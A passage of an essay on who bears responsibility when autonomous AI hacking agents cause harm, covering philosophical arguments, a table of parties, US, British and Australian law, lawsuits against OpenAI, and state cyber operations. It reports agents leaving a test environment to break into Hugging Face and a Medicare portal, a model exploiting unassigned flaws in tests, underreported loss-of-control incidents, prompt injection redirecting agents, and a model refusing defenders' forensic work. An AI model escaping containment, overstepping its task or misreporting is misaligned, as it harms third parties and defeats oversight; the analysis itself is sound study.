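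That objection is much weaker if people blame the commander for launching the weapon instead of for the weapon's choice. Releasing a badly tested agent near a hospital's network is reckless even if nothing goes wrong. Matthias allows in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift might similarly be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Blame still seems inappropriate when the launch was reasonable and the harm was completely unexpected.

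Another reply is that people can share responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for it across the whole military chain of command. This denies an assumption made by Sparrow, who clears the programmers and the commander separately without considering whether each might be partly to blame. Luciano Floridi, whose theory Happe and colleagues discuss, goes further and holds everyone who causally contributed to the harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. That rejects Matthias' requirement of control altogether. It would initially make a volunteer who once fixed a bug in a network scanner fully responsible, though this default can be overridden.

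Institutions can also assign responsibility before anything happens. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that managers can question or punish a colleague who approves a change, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has designed the system to assign responsibility. On this view, responsibility doesn't have to depend on who controlled the machine, because a person can accept it as part of a job. Sparrow would object that the job-holder may then suffer for something they couldn't prevent. This is a good objection to prison but a weak one to compensation, because societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault, as Matthias notes.

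### What each party could foresee and prevent

Happe and colleagues explain why agents make responsibility especially hard to assign in hacking. They describe three kinds of indeterminacy:

- **Behaviour.** Besides varying from run to run, an agent may invent a reason for an action afterwards, so investigators may never learn why it attacked a particular system.
- **Impact.** Because the agent is not made for one known flaw, its builder can't warn the affected company in advance. A hostile web page might even redirect the agent against a stranger.
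- **Users.** People can run an agent without the training, technical or ethical, that professional testers receive.

Older tools had some of these properties. Metasploit gave many more people access to attack code, but its operator still chose the target. With agents, all three change together, so limits in one area no longer make up for missing limits in another.

The table applies this to an intrusion that somebody ordered. Happe and colleagues discuss all these parties except the host, the company whose servers the attacker rents.

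| Party | Could foresee | Could prevent | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who starts it | The break-in, and that it might spread | All of it, by not starting | Data, money or intelligence |
| Builder of the agent software | That some users would attack others, but not whom | Unsafe default settings and missing logs | Sales, reputation or publications |
| Maker of the model | Misuse in general, and particular cases if it monitors | Some access and some requests, but little once the model is public | Fees or wider use |
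| Host | Little, without a complaint or suspicious traffic | Further use of a server it knows about | Rent |
| Target | That someone would attack eventually | Known flaws and unnecessary access | Nothing |

The person who starts the attack has the most control and usually the most to gain. The builder's responsibility is harder to judge. Happe and colleagues imagine a builder who adds the best available safeguards to a testing agent. Someone later installs a better model, which gets past the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. They conclude that the builder helped cause the harm and may still bear some responsibility because of their role, but deserves less blame.

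This somewhat understates builders' responsibility. Happe and Cito's own testing agent, cochise, became 16 to 25 times more successful with newer models. A builder who lets users change the model can therefore expect some future model to defeat the safeguards, even without knowing how.

A model maker has more control over how its model is used if customers can reach it only through the maker's servers, because the maker can monitor requests and close accounts. But its safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the model refused. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

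Targets can sometimes use AI to protect themselves better than before. With help from Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Volunteers who maintain small projects may lack the time to do the same. Someone who breaks into a poorly secured login server is still responsible for the attack.

Happe and colleagues generally favour open-weight models, but recommend that makers restrict access to models with offensive abilities and check who their customers are. They want toolmakers to keep logs, test with at least two models and publish what their software can and can't refuse to do. They also want governments to require human oversight in regulated organisations and fund the maintainers of open-source software, and researchers to keep a person in the loop whenever an agent leaves a contained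 test. As the paper acknowledges, criminals will ignore these recommendations, so their main effect would be to give courts and customers a standard for judging everyone else.

### When somebody ordered the attack

The law is clearest when a person orders an unlawful attack and leaves the method to agents. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which creates criminal and civil liability. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that knowingly exploiting a flaw to enter another organisation's systems is a crime under the CFAA. The hacker who sent agents against online shops in four countries wanted them to break in, so it should not matter that the agents chose which flaws to exploit.

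The 2026 ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* gives this view some support. The case concerned an agent that helps people use a website, and the court held that the user, not the AI tool, was accessing the site. According to Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026), who counts as accessing the site may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts it. A hacker whose agent runs on a company's servers might therefore argue that the company did the accessing, even though the hacker had entered the target.

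Prosecutors would have more difficulty with victims the hacker did not choose. If the hacker told the agents to try every stolen password everywhere, the intent covers the engine supplier as well as the shipyard, but it might cover only the shipyard if the hacker had ruled out other companies. For damage, the CFAA requires only recklessness, as long as the break-in itself was intentional.

The toolmaker and the model maker will rarely share the hacker's guilt, because they usually know nothing about the attack. A victim might still sue them for negligence, especially if nobody can find the hacker. The victim would have to show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused their loss. That would be hard if the hacker had tricked a company with decent safeguards, and easier if the company had ignored warnings about the hacker.

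### When nobody ordered it

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and into the Australian Medicare portal during a research task. OpenAI had made the model, set the work and run the test environment, so responsibility can't be passed between a separate operator, builder and model maker. Legal liability is harder to establish because the CFAA requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company could be liable under the Act for such an agent.

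In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI with a crime, and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the lab. One difference is intent. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction in 1991 because he had meant the worm to enter computers without permission, even if the damage was accidental, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in a closed environment.

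The evidence of carelessness is much stronger. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* by seldo says that a paper on the same test, co-written by OpenAI researchers, had appeared two months earlier. In that paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 210 challenges, but 90 did not count because the model had used a flaw other than the assigned one. This was a warning, although using the wrong flaw inside a test is less serious than leaving the test. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted afterwards that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

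Carelessness may not be a crime, however. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer-misuse law where someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do real harm. In Australia, the lawyer Blaine Hattie called agents "a poor fit" for unauthorised-access offences, in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. Prosecutors must prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had any intent or knowledge the offence requires.

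### Lawsuits and new offences

Civil claims avoid much of this problem because many don't require intent and the standard of proof is lower. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* predicted that prosecutors might turn to civil statutes for this reason, and American officials have done so.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the figure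 does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction, the total would be about $88 million. The state also wants a court order requiring monitoring and secure test environments, which could matter more than either sum.

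National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) describes two earlier suits. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued under California's computer-access law. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. The agents did not break into any of the three plaintiffs' systems, so these cases may do little to settle what a hacked company can recover.

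A California law, AB 316, also prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest appeal to a responsibility gap, but defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which leaves Matthias' point about prediction for the court to consider.

Australia has brought no charges. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether Australia could do so, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In November, the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and opened no criminal investigation. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* lists a privacy claim as one civil route, but that also looks weak here because OpenAI found no evidence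 that its agent had reached patients' records.

The government has instead accepted 18 recommendations for reform, Information Age reports. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models do harm that the companies did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Ministers also plan a regulator that could penalise companies for reporting incidents slowly. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Parliament will not receive the planned AI standards until 2027.

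If a company's guilt depends on what it knew, it has a reason not to watch its agents too closely. An offence of failing to prevent harm would correct that incentive, because guilt would depend on whether the company took reasonable steps, and failing to watch its agents would be evidence against it.

### Supplying agents to a state

AI companies are also becoming suppliers to offensive operations. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that opened the way to using their AI on classified systems. In June, press reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations.

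In August, a presidential memorandum ordered a programme that would let approved companies, under federal control, conduct operations against foreign cybercriminals. It bars operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, but does not exclude AI agents. If the intelligence agencies can't clearly show that a group is connected to a foreign government, companies may treat it as a permitted target. An AI agent operated by an American company could therefore attack a state's hackers by mistake.

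A company's responsibility depends on its role. One that only licenses a model may know neither the target nor the date, and its main duty is to be honest about the model's limits. In Sparrow's argument, programmers escape blame partly because they disclosed those limits, so a company that hid its agents' tendency to stray from their assigned task would lose that defence. A company that prepares agents for a particular mission can foresee much more. One that runs the operation itself puts its employees in the position of the officer in the shipyard case. Their own government can authorise the work, but the target's country can still prosecute them.

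Just Security proposes eight safeguards for AI operations under the programme. They include realistic testing, a way to shut agents down, tamper-proof logs, stronger penalties for negligent or reckless companies, and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. The logs could show whether the state or the supplier had chosen the target, which would also protect careful companies.

A company's usage rules are terms between the company and its customer. They let the company close an account but usually give the victim no rights. A government can also negotiate different terms or pressure a company over who else gets access. Happe and colleagues cite the White House's opposition to Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to more companies.

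Monitoring is more effective, though it often works late. Anthropic shut down the operations it described in September 2026, but some of the attackers had already taken large amounts of data. One attacker spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from another organisation, and compromised a French retail chain. Checking customers' identities doesn't help when the attacker is using a legitimate customer's key. A company also can't monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, and public frameworks such as PentAGI now supply much of the other software an attacker needs.

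On a classified network, the supplier may see very little of what its model does, so the state would have to do most of the monitoring. The supplier could still insist on records that it can inspect after an incident.
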